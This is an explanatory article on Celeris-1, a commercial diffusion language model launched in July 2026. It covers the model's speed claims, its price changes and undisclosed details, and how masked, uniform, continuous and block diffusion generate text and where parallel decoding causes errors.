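# Celeris-1, the diffusion language model announced in July 2026

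## What Celeris announced and what it sells

Celeris-1 is a commercial language model that the start-up Celeris released in July 2026. It drafts many words at once and corrects the draft over a few passes, whereas most language models write one word at a time. This method is called diffusion and is also used in image generators. Celeris markets the model mainly for its speed. At launch, the company claimed a median response time of 158 milliseconds on short prompts and a score of 75.9% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and reasoning.

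Celeris's founders, Tom Hamer and Jesse Clark, earlier started Marqo, a Melbourne company that sold vector search to online shops. Vector search turns each product or document into a list of numbers and looks for lists that are close together, so it can find results that share no keywords with the query. Both founders came from Amazon, according to Startup Daily's *Blackbird doubles down on ex Amazon duo in $19.4 million Series A* (2024). Lightspeed Venture Partners, which now backs Celeris too, led that Series A round, worth US$12.5 million, and Marqo planned to spend part of the money on moving its headquarters to San Francisco. This history partly explains the product, since a shop's search box has to respond while the customer is still looking at it, and Celeris recommends its model for rewriting search queries, among other jobs.

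Sources give different release dates for Celeris-1, probably because they refer to different events. Celeris dates its benchmarks and release to 22 July 2026, when it seems to have opened the model to developers. The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, in its profile *Celeris-1*, gives 24 July. The comparison site modelcompare.dev, in *Celeris 1*, gives 25 July, but for the version that the reseller NanoGPT offered its customers. These two dates are probably when outside firms listed the model. Celeris (2026) issued its press release from San Francisco on 27 July, under a headline about "Unlocking Real-Time AI".

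### Tokens, passes and waiting times

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units that are usually a word or part of a word. Prices, length limits and speeds are all measured in tokens. An ordinary language model is autoregressive, which means it writes one token at a time, each based on all the tokens before it. Each new token requires one run of the neural network, called a forward pass. An answer of 300 tokens takes about 300 forward passes, and each must finish before the next can begin.

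A diffusion language model starts from masked or random tokens and turns them into text over several passes, settling many positions in each. The gain from this parallelism is usually measured in tokens per forward pass, the average number of final output tokens each run of the network produces. Plain autoregressive decoding produces close to one. *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (Thakoor, 2026) reported around 20 for DiffusionGemma, an experimental model that refines blocks of 256 tokens in parallel.

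Users notice response time, the time from sending a request to receiving the complete answer. It depends on the time to first token, which is the wait before the first piece of the answer arrives, and on output speed, the number of tokens the model produces per second. Suppose a model takes half a second to deliver its first token and then produces 1,000 tokens per second. A 500-token answer takes one second in total. The output speed is 1,000 tokens per second if measured from the first token, or 500 if measured from the request. Either figure is defensible, so anyone comparing two companies' numbers has to know which one each company used.

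In a September provider comparison, *Celeris-1 Benchmarks y análisis de proveedores de API*, Artificial Analysis measured output speed from the arrival of the first chunk of text. It also calculated an end-to-end response time for a 500-token answer, which includes the initial wait. For services that do not stream, and so send an answer only once it is complete, the firm counted the time to receive the whole answer as the time to first token. That convention could matter for a diffusion model, because many of its tokens become final together.

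When an answer is very short, the initial wait makes up nearly all of the response time. If the hypothetical model above returns a single word, such as the name of the department that should handle a complaint, doubling its output speed saves a millisecond or less. Much of the work Celeris intends for its model is of this kind, so response time on short requests is a more useful figure to its customers than tokens per second.

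Celeris-1 has no reasoning mode, a setting in which many current models write out extended working before answering. Artificial Analysis classes it as a model that responds directly. Extended working often helps with hard problems, but the user has to wait while the model generates the extra tokens. Comparisons of speed and accuracy therefore depend heavily on whether the rival model had its reasoning switched on.

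### Prices, limits and features

Developers use Celeris-1 through an API, which lets their software send requests to Celeris's servers and get text back. Artificial Analysis' *Celeris* confirms that the API follows the format OpenAI established for its models. A developer whose program already uses an OpenAI model can try Celeris-1 by changing little more than the web address and model name.

The product developers could buy in the first week was much more limited and expensive than the one on sale in the autumn.

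| | Late July 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million input tokens | $2.00 | $0.20 |
| Price per million output tokens | $6.00 | $0.70 |
| Context window | 8,192 tokens | 131,072 tokens |
| Accepted input | Text | Text and images |
| Tool calling | No | Yes |
| Structured output | No | Yes |

The context window is the amount of text, prompt and answer together, that a model can handle in one request. Artificial Analysis equates Celeris-1's present window with about 197 pages of A4. The original window was a sixteenth of that, or about twelve pages. This was too small for at least two of the five standard workloads that modelcompare.dev uses to estimate the cost of each model it lists: a code review with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, and a single step of an automated agent with 12,000 tokens of input. The site still estimated what both would cost on Celeris-1.

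Tool calling lets a model request actions from other software, such as looking up an order or issuing a refund, in a form the software can carry out directly. Structured output lets it return data in a fixed format, commonly JSON, instead of free prose. A customer-support bot needs both to do more than chat. Valiopt, which helps companies tune their support automation, reported in *Celeris launches a new LLM focused on speed* that Celeris-1 had lacked native tool calling at launch and that Celeris had since added it. The post was online by 3 August, so Celeris added tool calling less than two weeks after launch. The dates of two other additions are less certain, but Celeris had enlarged the context window by September, and the model accepted images by November.

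Celeris appears to have launched the model at $2 for input and $6 for output, then cut those prices by 90% and 88% between early August and September. The early listing at $2 and $6 came from NanoGPT, a reseller that could have added its own margin, though a tenfold margin would be remarkable. Valiopt, however, gave the same figures as Celeris's own price. Working Not Working's *How the Celeris-1 Model Makes AI Responses Faster* did too, but this promotional article from late July is weak evidence on its own because its writer may have copied the figures from elsewhere. By September, Artificial Analysis was recording $0.20 and $0.70 on Celeris's own API. No announcement or explanation of the cut has been found.

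One of modelcompare.dev's standard workloads is a company knowledge base that answers questions from retrieved documents, with 5,000 tokens of input and 500 of output per question. A thousand such answers cost $13 at the launch prices and $1.35 at the later prices.

The price cut also made Valiopt's early conclusion that Celeris-1 was fast but expensive out of date. The model then cost between five and eight times as much as its closest rival in the test, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT OSS 120B running on Cerebras's specialised chips. Valiopt listed the rival's prices as $0.35 per million input tokens and $0.75 per million output tokens. Celeris's current prices are lower than those figures by about 43% for input and 7% for output. Celeris may have cut its prices to compete, but that is only a guess. The cut also doesn't show that the model became cheaper to run, since start-ups often sell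 below cost to win customers.

Artificial Analysis now describes the prices as moderate, with medians of $0.21 for input and $0.70 for output among comparable models. But it compares proprietary models with others in the same price range, so a result near the median is partly due to how it chooses the comparison group.

A second, quieter reduction came later in the autumn. It concerns cached input, meaning text that the server has recently processed and need not process again, such as the long instructions that a support bot sends with every request. Artificial Analysis publishes a blended price that weights cached input, fresh input and output in the ratio 7:2:1. In September the blended price of Celeris-1 was $0.25, which is exactly what the formula yields if cached tokens cost as much as fresh ones:

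0.7 × $0.20 + 0.2 × $0.20 + 0.1 × $0.70 = $0.25

By late November the blended price had dropped to $0.12, while the list prices for fresh input and output stayed the same. Only a lower price for cached input can account for the drop, and that price works out to one or two cents per million tokens. Only applications that resend the same text would save money, and one that sends the same long preamble thousands of times a day would save a good deal.

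### What Celeris recommends it for

Celeris aims the model at short, frequent tasks inside larger systems. Routing means deciding where to send a request, such as to the billing department or a more capable model. Extraction means pulling particular values, such as an invoice number and a total, from a document. Scoring means grading text, often text that another model has just written. Query rewriting means turning a user's loosely worded question into a better search query before the system consults its database. Working Not Working also lists live voice agents and the moderation of toxic content.

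In all of these jobs, a person or another program is waiting for a result, which is usually brief. A single question to a support bot might set off a routing call, a rewritten query, a search, and a scoring call on the draft answer before the customer sees a reply. The customer will notice the total delay if each model call takes a second, but may not if each takes a fifth of a second. For this work, Celeris-1 has to be good enough at narrow decisions, but it doesn't have to be the most capable model in the system. How well it makes those decisions is a separate question from how well it scores on an academic test such as MMLU-Pro.

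Celeris advises developers to use another model for very long texts. That advice suited the original 8,192-token window but seems slightly at odds with the larger window of 131,072 tokens. However, a model can accept a long document without handling it well, so developers who plan to fill the window have reason to test that first.

### What Celeris has not disclosed

Celeris has not disclosed the model's training data, full architecture, or number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the network, and the usual measure of a model's size), or whether it started from an existing model. It also has not released the weights (the learned parameter values), which others would need to run the model on their own machines.

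Celeris has not published Celeris-1's parameter count, the existing model it was built from, if any, or how much training it took. These details are public for DiffusionGemma. Thakoor states that it has 25.2 billion parameters, of which 3.8 billion are active at a time, and that it began as Gemma 4, an autoregressive model. Turning it into a diffusion model took fewer than 10% of the training tokens used for the original.

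Celeris-1's size matters most for judging the speed claim. Small models run faster whatever method they use, because each forward pass takes less computation. If Celeris-1 is small, part of its speed comes from its size rather than from diffusion, and a fair comparison would be with autoregressive models of similar size. Its parameter count is unknown, so no one can confidently choose which models to compare it with.

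Whether Celeris started from an existing model affects how to interpret its accuracy scores. Training a diffusion language model from scratch has historically taken a lot of compute. *Continuous diffusion language models* (2026) reports that in 2023 Gulrajani and Hashimoto found a 64-fold disadvantage in training efficiency for Plaid-1B, a continuous diffusion model. Methods have improved since, and the figure may not apply to the type of diffusion Celeris uses, but a young company would still have good reason to convert an existing model, as was done for DiffusionGemma. If Celeris did so, some of the credit for its test scores belongs to whoever trained the original. The training data raise a similar doubt, because a model trained on the questions in a public test can score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure.

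It is unclear whether Celeris-1 drafts its whole answer at once or uses block diffusion, which works on one block of tokens at a time, from left to right. Working Not Working describes it both ways within a few paragraphs, as refining blocks of text and as drafting the entire output simultaneously. The choice affects how soon the user can see the first words and how response time grows with the length of the answer.

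Celeris-1's weights are closed, and Artificial Analysis lists Celeris as its only provider. Every outside measurement of the model's speed therefore also depends on Celeris's servers, its network and the number of customers using them that day. If the weights were open, a tester could run Celeris-1 and a rival model on the same hardware to see how much the design alone contributes to speed.

No safety evaluation of Celeris-1 by Celeris has come to light either. The larger AI companies usually publish one with a major model, often as part of a document called a system card. These evaluations typically cover how readily the model helps with dangerous requests, how easily users can talk it out of a refusal, and whether text planted in a web page or an email can hijack it. Celeris may have run such tests privately. Hijacking became a more practical concern once Celeris added tool calling, because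 a model that routes support tickets reads text written by strangers, and with tools it can act on what it reads.

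## How a diffusion language model writes text

A diffusion language model learns to repair damaged text. During training, the network receives ordinary text that a program has damaged to a random degree, and it learns to predict the original. To write something new, the model starts from fully damaged text and repairs it over several passes. Image generators do the same with random changes to the colours of pixels. Text is made of discrete tokens, which can't be changed by small amounts, so the designers of a language model have to decide what the damage should consist of. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues, 2026) notes that most open diffusion language models use masking, which replaces tokens with a blank marker.

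### Training on text with gaps

*Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind LLaDA, a masked diffusion model with 8 billion parameters. For each passage of training text, the program picks a masking level t at random between 0 and 1, then hides each token independently with probability t. The network reads the whole masked passage at once and outputs, for each hidden token, a probability for every token in its vocabulary. At t = 0.1, about one token in ten is hidden, and the surrounding words are usually enough to identify it. At t = 0.9, only scattered words remain, and the network can often do no better than favour common words.

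Training adjusts the network to lower a single number, the loss. Each hidden token contributes its cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct token. A probability of 0.9 costs 0.11, and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6. The loss adds up these costs and divides by t:

loss = average of [ (1/t) × sum over hidden tokens of −log p(correct token | visible tokens) ]

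Training averages the loss over passages, masking levels and random choices of which tokens to hide, and visible tokens add nothing to the loss. As *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (2025) explains, dividing by the masking level t compensates for the number of hidden tokens. A passage of 100 tokens has about 20 hidden at t = 0.2 and 80 at t = 0.8, so without the division the heavily masked passages would dominate training.

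The same weighting makes the diffusion loss an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood of real text, the quantity that autoregressive training minimises, which measures how improbable the text is under the model. The reason is clearer if we uncover a hidden passage one token at a time in random order and record each token's cross-entropy just before uncovering it. For any single order, these cross-entropies add up to exactly the negative log-probability of the passage, by the same chain rule that lets an autoregressive model multiply its next-token probabilities together. When k tokens are still hidden, each is equally likely to be next, so the expected cross-entropy of the next token is the average over all k. Once averaged over t, the 1/t weighting counts this average exactly once for each k. The loss therefore equals the expected total over all possible orders, as *Your Absorbing Discrete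 Diffusion Secretly Models the Conditional Distributions of Clean Data* (2024) proved.

A model that generates tokens in a random order gives a passage the average of its probabilities under all the orders. Suppose there are only two orders, and they give the passage probabilities of 0.04 and 0.01. The average probability is 0.025, and its negative logarithm is 3.69. The negative logarithms of the two probabilities are 3.22 and 4.61, which average 3.91. The training loss is this second kind of average, which is never lower than the negative logarithm of the average probability. Training therefore minimises an upper bound on the quantity that autoregressive training minimises directly.

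BERT, an older language model, also learned by filling gaps, but always at the same masking rate. Nie and colleagues point out that the varying rate is what makes LLaDA a proper generator of text. Varying the rate also has a practical use, since a model that starts from fully masked text needs practice on text that is almost entirely masked. The bound assumes that the model uncovers text in very small steps. Generation departs from that assumption when the model settles several tokens in one pass, which is where the speed comes from.

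To turn LLaDA into an assistant, Nie and colleagues trained it further on 4.5 million pairs of prompts and responses. They hid tokens only in the responses, so the model learned to fill in a response given the full prompt.

### From blanks to a sentence

A masked diffusion model answers a prompt by placing a row of blanks after it and predicting every blank at once. It keeps the predictions with the highest probabilities, turns the rest back into blanks, and runs the network again on the partly filled row.

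Suppose a customer asks a support bot when a refund is coming, and the prompt includes shop records that list the date as Friday. The model has six blanks to fill in three passes, so it finalizes two tokens in each pass. The table shows its best guess for each position, with invented probabilities. Bold marks the pass in which the model finalizes a token.

| Position | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
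| 1 | We (0.47) | **Your (0.94)** | Your |
| 2 | **refund (0.91)** | refund | refund |
| 3 | will (0.61) | **will (0.90)** | will |
| 4 | be (0.38) | arrive (0.55) | **arrive (0.81)** |
| 5 | on (0.50) | by (0.52) | **by (0.66)** |
| 6 | **Friday (0.88)** | Friday | Friday |

In the first pass, the model settles "refund" and "Friday", which the prompt makes nearly certain, and discards its other four guesses. One of these was "We", a reasonable opening while the sentence could still have begun "We will pay you". With "refund" fixed in second place, "Your" becomes much more likely, and the model settles it along with "will" in the second pass. The third pass fills the last two gaps. The model has written six tokens in three forward passes, or two per pass, whereas an autoregressive model would write one per pass. But because it chooses "arrive" and "by" simultaneously, neither choice can depend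 on the other. These two words fit together, but tokens chosen in parallel can be incompatible.

The number of passes is adjustable. With six passes the model would settle one token at a time, and with a single pass it would accept all its first guesses, including "We refund will be on Friday". In theory, the model should keep a random selection of its predictions, because training hid tokens at random. Nie and colleagues instead kept the predictions in which the model was most confident, and according to Kuleshov and colleagues, every open diffusion language model now uses some rule based on confidence.

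This procedure doesn't require the model to work from left to right, and it didn't in the example. But Li, Muhtar and colleagues (2026) report in *Why Diffusion Language Models Struggle with Truly Parallel (Non-Autoregressive) Decoding?* that fast diffusion models often drift towards left-to-right writing. They attribute much of this to a mismatch between the training objective and the highly sequential training data.

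### The network is usually still a transformer

Diffusion replaces one-by-one generation, but the model can still be a transformer, the type of neural network inside nearly all current language models. A transformer builds up a representation of each token by drawing on other tokens in the text, an operation called attention. In an autoregressive transformer, a restriction called the causal mask stops each position from drawing on later tokens, which don't exist yet when the model is generating text. LLaDA is a transformer without this restriction, so it can use the words both before and after a gap to fill it.

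*Mercury* (2025) describes an earlier commercial diffusion model, from the company Inception, that also uses a transformer. Kuleshov and colleagues write that diffusion specifies how to train a network and sample from it, "not its architecture". Researchers have also used masked diffusion with a state-space model, a different kind of network, to generate DNA sequences. A transformer is the most likely guess for Celeris-1, but a diffusion model could use another kind of network.

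### Noise that the model can revise

A plain masked diffusion model cannot change a token once it has filled it in. If the first pass in the example had fixed "We" at the start, the later passes would have had to build a sentence around it. Uniform diffusion avoids this by replacing tokens with random ones from the whole vocabulary instead of masking them. Generation starts from random tokens, and a half-finished draft might read "Your refund violin arrive by Friday", with no marker to show which word is wrong. The network has to learn which tokens are noise and what they should become. It predicts a token for every position on every pass, and any of them may still change.

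DiffusionGemma, Google's open model, works this way. According to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, each pass ranks the positions by entropy, which measures how widely the network spreads its probabilities over different tokens. The sampler, which turns these predictions into a new draft, accepts the most certain tokens until their combined entropy reaches a small budget. It fills the other positions with new random tokens. It therefore replaces a token it accepted on one pass if the network has become unsure of it by the next. Generation stops once average entropy is very low and two successive passes give the same text. The limit is 48 passes for each block of 256 tokens, but the average is about 12, with fewer for structured text such as code and more for ordinary prose.

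Refilling a position with noise would normally discard what the network had worked out about it so far. If the network had narrowed the choice to "arrive" or "come", for instance, the next pass would have to start again from a random word. DiffusionGemma keeps this information by feeding each pass's probabilities into the next, a technique called self-conditioning.

Kuleshov and colleagues say that masked models typically train faster than uniform models and reach lower perplexity, meaning they predict real text better. Uniform models are better at correcting errors, which lets them settle more tokens per pass. Designers can also let a masked model revise its text by turning some settled tokens back into blanks. But revision isn't always useful. In small tests of a uniform model, Ye, Kudo and colleagues (2026), in *Sumi 墨*, found that extra passes mostly changed tokens and then changed them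 back.

### Noise added to numbers

Every language model turns each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers. Continuous diffusion adds noise to these numbers instead of replacing tokens, much as an image generator adds noise to pixels. The network gradually removes the noise, and the system then converts each list back into a token, for example by choosing the nearest entry in the vocabulary. During generation, the numbers at a position can therefore fall between those of two words, which is not possible in a masked model's draft.

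Converting embeddings back to tokens is a weak point. Real tokens occupy a tiny part of the space of possible embeddings, and the DiffusionGemma team notes that generation can drift into the empty regions between them, where the nearest token may be unrelated to the sentence. Training also has to concentrate on a fairly narrow range of noise levels, because most levels either leave every token easy to recognise or make it unrecognisable, and the network learns little from either.

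*Continuous diffusion language models* describes how this approach flourished in 2022, nearly disappeared from new research after 2023, and returned in 2026. The post attributes the revival mainly to methods for generating text in very few passes, which work better with continuous noise than with masks.

### Writing in blocks

The basic methods fill a canvas whose length is fixed in advance. LLaDA can produce a shorter answer by filling the rest of the canvas with end-of-text tokens, but it cannot write past the end. It also has to reprocess the whole canvas on every pass. An autoregressive model avoids this with a key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for the text so far. Those results stay valid because they don't depend on later tokens. In LLaDA, the results for each token depend on every other token, so filling one gap can change all the results.

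Arriola, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *Block Diffusion*, addressed both problems by dividing the text into blocks. The model writes the blocks in order from left to right, and uses diffusion inside each one. In the notation of probability:

log p(text) = sum over blocks of log p(block | all earlier blocks)

The answer can be any length, because the model keeps adding blocks until it produces an end token. Finished blocks don't change, so the system can store and reuse their intermediate results. It can also send each finished block to the user while working on the next. A model that refines the whole answer together has nothing final to show until late in the process.

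DiffusionGemma, for example, needs three blocks for a 600-token answer. At 12 passes per block, plus one after each of the first two blocks to store its results, it makes 38 passes. A plain autoregressive model would need about 600.

In the designs that Kuleshov and colleagues compare, the block size is 16 tokens for NVIDIA's Nemotron Diffusion, 32 for the LLaDA family and 256 for DiffusionGemma. With a block size of one, the method becomes autoregressive. When Arriola and colleagues tried this, they expected the two methods to perform equally, but the diffusion version had a worse perplexity, 25.56 against 22.88 for the autoregressive model. This was because random masking hid only half of the tokens on average, which gave the network half as many predictions to learn from. The gap disappeared once they hid every token. With larger blocks, the bound on the likelihood becomes looser.

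Writing in blocks brings back part of the restriction that diffusion was meant to remove, because each block has to wait for the one before. Even DiffusionGemma, which revises freely within a block, cannot correct an error in an earlier one. *Set Diffusion* (2026) argues that fixed blocks also limit parallel writing and make it harder to fill a gap in the middle of a text. Its method lets a model work on arbitrary sets of positions instead.

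A model trained to fill whole canvases can also write in blocks, as Nie and colleagues showed with LLaDA. But its network was trained to use the full text in both directions, so it can reuse stored results only approximately, as *Encoder-Decoder Diffusion Language Models for Efficient Training and Inference* (2025) explains. Training with blocks from the start fixes this, but it can roughly double the compute needed for training, because the network must process both a clean and a damaged copy of each passage.

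### Converting an autoregressive model

A trained autoregressive model already has most of what a diffusion model needs, including grammar, factual knowledge and perhaps the ability to follow instructions. Developers can therefore start from its weights and train it to generate text by diffusion. *Don't Retrain, Align* (2026) describes a simple version in which developers remove the causal mask, train the network to fill gaps in text, and leave the rest of the transformer architecture unchanged.

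In an autoregressive model, the network's output at the fifth token predicts the sixth, but a diffusion model needs a prediction for each gap. The usual solution when converting an autoregressive model is to keep this offset and read the prediction for each gap from the position before it, so that the network can keep using what it learned about predicting the next token.

Starting from trained weights saves a lot of computation. In *PreDiff-LM* (2026), a converted model reached a perplexity below 50 within 8,000 training steps, while a reference model trained from scratch needed about 350,000. That comparison leaves out the computation used to train the original model, but this matters less to a developer who can download that model for free.

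*LLaDA2.0* (2025) reports that switching a model directly to the new objective makes training unstable and causes severe loss of existing knowledge. It recommends enlarging the blocks gradually. Writing in blocks of one token amounts to autoregressive writing, so the model can move from one method to the other in small steps. Conversion also works for uniform noise. *UNIFUSION* (2026) converted the small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, directly to uniform diffusion, with results comparable to those from converting it to masked diffusion first.

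DiffusionGemma processes the prompt and the finished blocks with the causal restriction, so that it can store the results, and lifts the restriction only for the block it is writing. The same weights are used in both cases. They can also generate text one token at a time, with test scores between those of the original Gemma 4 and those of the diffusion mode.

### Cutting the number of passes

A newly trained diffusion model may need many passes to write well. At that stage, DiffusionGemma improved as its limit was raised, up to 192 passes per 256-token block, which is close to one token at a time. With a limit of 48, it often began reasoning sensibly and then got stuck repeating the same tokens.

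Distillation trains a model to do in a few passes what it, or another model, does in many. In progressive distillation, a student model learns to do two of its teacher's passes in one, then becomes the teacher for the next round. Three rounds reduce 64 passes to eight. Each pass takes as much computation as before, so the saving comes entirely from running fewer passes.

Distillation helps partly because it trains the network on its own half-finished drafts. Ordinary training uses randomly corrupted human writing, but when the network generates text, it has to continue its own drafts, which contain different kinds of errors. The DiffusionGemma team combined distillation with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, and average output on tests of science questions and programming rose from 5 tokens per forward pass to nearly 20.

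Distillation doesn't remove the trade-off between speed and quality. Zheng, Liu and colleagues, in *Fast Language Generation through Discrete Diffusion Divergence Instruct*, report up to 64-fold acceleration with a distilled masked model. But the model's perplexity was 62.2 with eight passes and 18.4 with 128, so the extra passes still improved the text considerably. Using few passes is particularly hard for masked and uniform models because they choose the tokens in each pass independently, and with only one pass they can't make those tokens agree. A continuous model can in theory avoid this problem because its starting noise can determine the whole sentence at once, so even a one-step network could produce words that belong together.

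### What Celeris says about its method

Celeris says that its system combines parallel decoding with sequential processing where language needs it. Several quite different designs fit that description.

Block diffusion is the most obvious possibility, since it works in parallel inside each block and in sequence from one block to the next. Another is a model that drafts by diffusion and checks the draft autoregressively. In *Anatomy of a Diffusion Language Model*, Dborin says that NVIDIA's Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion was trained in both methods and can use one to check the other. This is a form of speculative decoding, in which a drafter that takes little compute proposes several tokens and the main model checks them in one forward pass. Dborin also describes DFlash, a small diffusion model that only drafts for a separate autoregressive model. Such a system would also fit Celeris's sentence, though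 it would be a stretch to call the whole system a diffusion language model.

A system could also use diffusion for easy requests and write one word at a time for difficult ones. The DiffusionGemma team suggests this use for its model's two modes. Even ordinary masked diffusion might count as a combination of the two methods, because a confidence rule postpones the words that depend most on others, and fast models tend towards writing from left to right.

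Taken literally, "where language needs it" suggests that the amount of sequential work depends on the text. That would make checking, switching or a confidence rule more likely than fixed blocks, which impose the same order on every text. But one sentence of product description is not enough to identify the design, and a model can combine these techniques.

The short answers that Celeris recommends the model for would give outsiders few clues about whether it writes in blocks. A routing label or a rewritten query fits inside one block of 32 or 256 tokens, so a block diffusion model would handle it the same way as a model that refines the whole answer at once. If a long answer streamed in bursts of equal length, that would suggest the model writes in blocks, unless Celeris's servers regroup the text before sending it.

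## Why parallel generation is faster and when it causes errors

Once a language model has processed the prompt, its output speed depends on how many tokens it gets from each forward pass and how long a pass takes:

output speed = tokens per forward pass ÷ time per forward pass

If a pass takes 5 milliseconds and yields one token, the model writes 200 tokens per second. With 20 tokens per pass, it would write 4,000 if a pass still took 5 milliseconds. In practice, a diffusion pass takes longer because the network processes a whole block of positions instead of one. Diffusion is faster if the number of tokens per pass grows by a larger factor than the time per pass.

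### Why a pass over many tokens costs little more

In every pass, the GPU (the chip that runs the model) has to read the active weights from its memory. If the weights take up 4 GB, which is about 4 billion parameters at one byte each, and the memory delivers 3.35 TB per second, as on Nvidia's H100, each pass takes at least about 1.2 milliseconds just to read the weights. An autoregressive model of this size that generates one token per pass for one user therefore can't exceed about 840 tokens per second.

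The arithmetic takes far less time than reading the weights. Each weight needs roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so a token requires about 8 billion operations. A GPU that performs 2,000 trillion operations per second, close to the H100's peak for one-byte numbers, would take 4 microseconds to do them. Its arithmetic units are therefore idle for more than 99% of the pass. Engineers call such work memory-bound. This GPU could process about 300 positions in one pass before the arithmetic took as long as reading the weights.

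Diffusion uses the idle arithmetic units. Kuleshov and colleagues note that designers often choose the block size so that the arithmetic matches what the hardware can do while it reads from memory. DiffusionGemma's 256-token blocks are quite close to the rough estimate above.

Real passes are slower than this minimum. The DiffusionGemma team reports that a DiffusionGemma pass over 256 positions took 3.2 times as long as a single-token pass of Gemma 4 on the same H100. One reason is that both are mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small subnetworks called experts and use only a few for each token. A single token uses eight experts in each layer, but a block of 256 tokens uses about 84 different ones, so the GPU must read many more weights. Choosing tokens also takes longer, at about 3 milliseconds for the whole block compared with 0.6 for one position.

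At 20 tokens per pass, the model is therefore about six times as fast as plain autoregressive writing (20 ÷ 3.2). The speed-up shrinks if the text needs more passes. With 48 passes per 256-token block, the model would average about five tokens per pass and be only 1.7 times as fast. With 80 passes, it would be no faster.

### The effect of a busy server

An autoregressive model can also use the idle arithmetic units if many people send requests at once. The server groups the requests into a batch, reads the weights once, and computes the next token for each one. With 100 users, the example model would produce 100 tokens per pass, and each user would wait only slightly longer than before. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), single-token decoding performs only one or two operations per byte it reads, so operators who want high total output use large batches.

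A diffusion model can handle fewer requests in one pass before the pass slows down. In the example, one user's block of 256 positions already uses most of the arithmetic the GPU can do while reading the weights. A second block exceeds that limit, so it and every further request make the pass longer.

On a fully loaded GPU, arithmetic per finished token matters most. An autoregressive model processes each position once. A diffusion model that takes 12 passes per block, plus one to store the result, processes each position 13 times. By that count, the autoregressive model could produce up to 13 times as much text in total. The real gap is probably smaller, because the GPU must also read each user's stored context, and batching doesn't reduce that work. Diffusion reads the context once per pass instead of once per token, which could help with long prompts, but the DiffusionGemma team did not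 test this under realistic traffic.

*How Efficient Are Diffusion Language Models?* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared the speed of two models of similar size, the autoregressive Llama 3.1 8B and the block diffusion model Fast-dLLM v2 7B, at different batch sizes. With one request at a time, the diffusion model was faster if it settled several tokens per pass and slower if it settled only one. Its speed advantage lasted for batches of up to about four requests with short prompts, or two with long prompts. DiffusionGemma stayed faster up to around 32 simultaneous requests, probably because it settles more tokens per pass than Fast-dLLM v2, though the two tests also used different chips and software.

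In *Beyond Next-Token Prediction*, Kim, Hooper and colleagues (2025) found that Llama 3's total output kept rising up to batches of 16 requests, while a block-wise version of LLaDA levelled off at about eight. The diffusion model settled only one token per pass, so it had no speed advantage to begin with, yet it still reached the GPU's limit with fewer requests. Diffusion models that reprocess the whole text in every pass reach that limit even sooner. *CDLM* (2025) estimates that they perform about 439 operations per byte of memory traffic even for a single request, well past the point where arithmetic becomes the limit.

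Reducing the number of passes doesn't always save time. *One Block Ahead* (2026) studies a way to make DiffusionGemma work on two blocks at once. This requires fewer passes, but each covers 512 positions instead of 256. The method is faster only if running fewer passes saves more time than the longer passes add.

Like any company that serves a diffusion model, Celeris has to choose how many requests share a GPU. Sharing it among more requests spreads the hardware cost but slows each response. Celeris-1's current prices are about a tenth of those at launch, so its speed under heavy traffic is worth checking separately from its speed on a lightly loaded server.

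### Words that don't fit together

When a diffusion model settles several tokens in one pass, it chooses each of them separately, based on the same draft. Suppose the prompt asks for a large American city, and the two possible answers, "New York" and "Los Angeles", are equally likely. For simplicity, treat each word as one token. The network correctly gives "New" and "Los" a probability of 50% each in the first position, and "York" and "Angeles" 50% each in the second. If the model draws both words in the same pass, it gets these results:

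| | York | Angeles |
|---|---|---|
| **New** | 25% | 25% |
| **Los** | 25% | 25% |

Half of the answers are "New Angeles" or "Los York". Training the network to predict each word's probability more accurately wouldn't help, because these probabilities are already correct. If the model instead chooses "New" first and then runs the network again, "York" becomes nearly certain. This avoids the error but requires a second pass.

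Taking the most probable word in each position doesn't reliably solve the problem either. Suppose the answer is "New York" with 40% probability, "Los Angeles" with 30% and "Los Alamos" with 30%. The most probable first word is "Los", at 60%, and the most probable second word is "York", at 40%, so the model would always answer "Los York".

Kuleshov and colleagues give the example of "she sell", a grammatical error that mixes "she sells" with "they sell". The mismatched words don't have to be next to each other. Dborin describes a prompt to repeat either of two sentences, for which parallel sampling can join the beginning of one to the end of the other.

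A confidence threshold prevents many of these errors. The model settles only the tokens whose probability exceeds a threshold such as 90%, or just the most probable token if none does. In the first example no word reaches 90%, so the model settles one and then the other. If two tokens each have a probability of at least 90%, the pair has a probability of at least 80%, because the chances of either being wrong add up to at most 20%. This guarantee weakens as the number of tokens grows. For 20 tokens at 90% it no longer rules anything out, and each token would need 99% to restore the guarantee of 80%. DiffusionGemma's limit on combined entropy avoids this weakness because it applies to the tokens' total uncertainty.

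Kang, Galim and colleagues (2025), in *ParallelBench*, use a quantity called total correlation to measure how much the tokens of an answer depend on one another once the prompt is known:

total correlation = sum of the entropies of the single tokens − entropy of the whole answer

In the example with two cities, each word has an entropy of one bit, like a coin toss, and so does the whole answer. The total correlation is therefore 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. It would be zero if the prompt fully determined the answer. An earlier proof showed that a model writing everything in one pass must miss the true distribution of answers by at least the total correlation, however good its network is. Kang and colleagues extended the proof to several passes, showing that the smallest possible error never rises as passes are added and reaches zero when the model settles one token at a time. *Sharp Convergence Rates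 for Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) proves that a sampler with exactly one step per token adds no error beyond the network's own mistakes.

### How many passes correct text needs

Whether a few passes are enough depends on what counts as good text. In *Theoretical Benefit and Limitation of Diffusion Language Model*, Feng, Geng and colleagues (2025) analysed fluency, measured by perplexity, and correctness, measured by the share of outputs that contain no impossible sequence. They assumed a masked diffusion model that predicts each masked token almost perfectly and uncovers positions at random. The text came from simple statistical languages. In an n-gram language, each token depends only on the n − 1 tokens before it. In a hidden Markov model, each token depends on a hidden state that changes from one token to the next.

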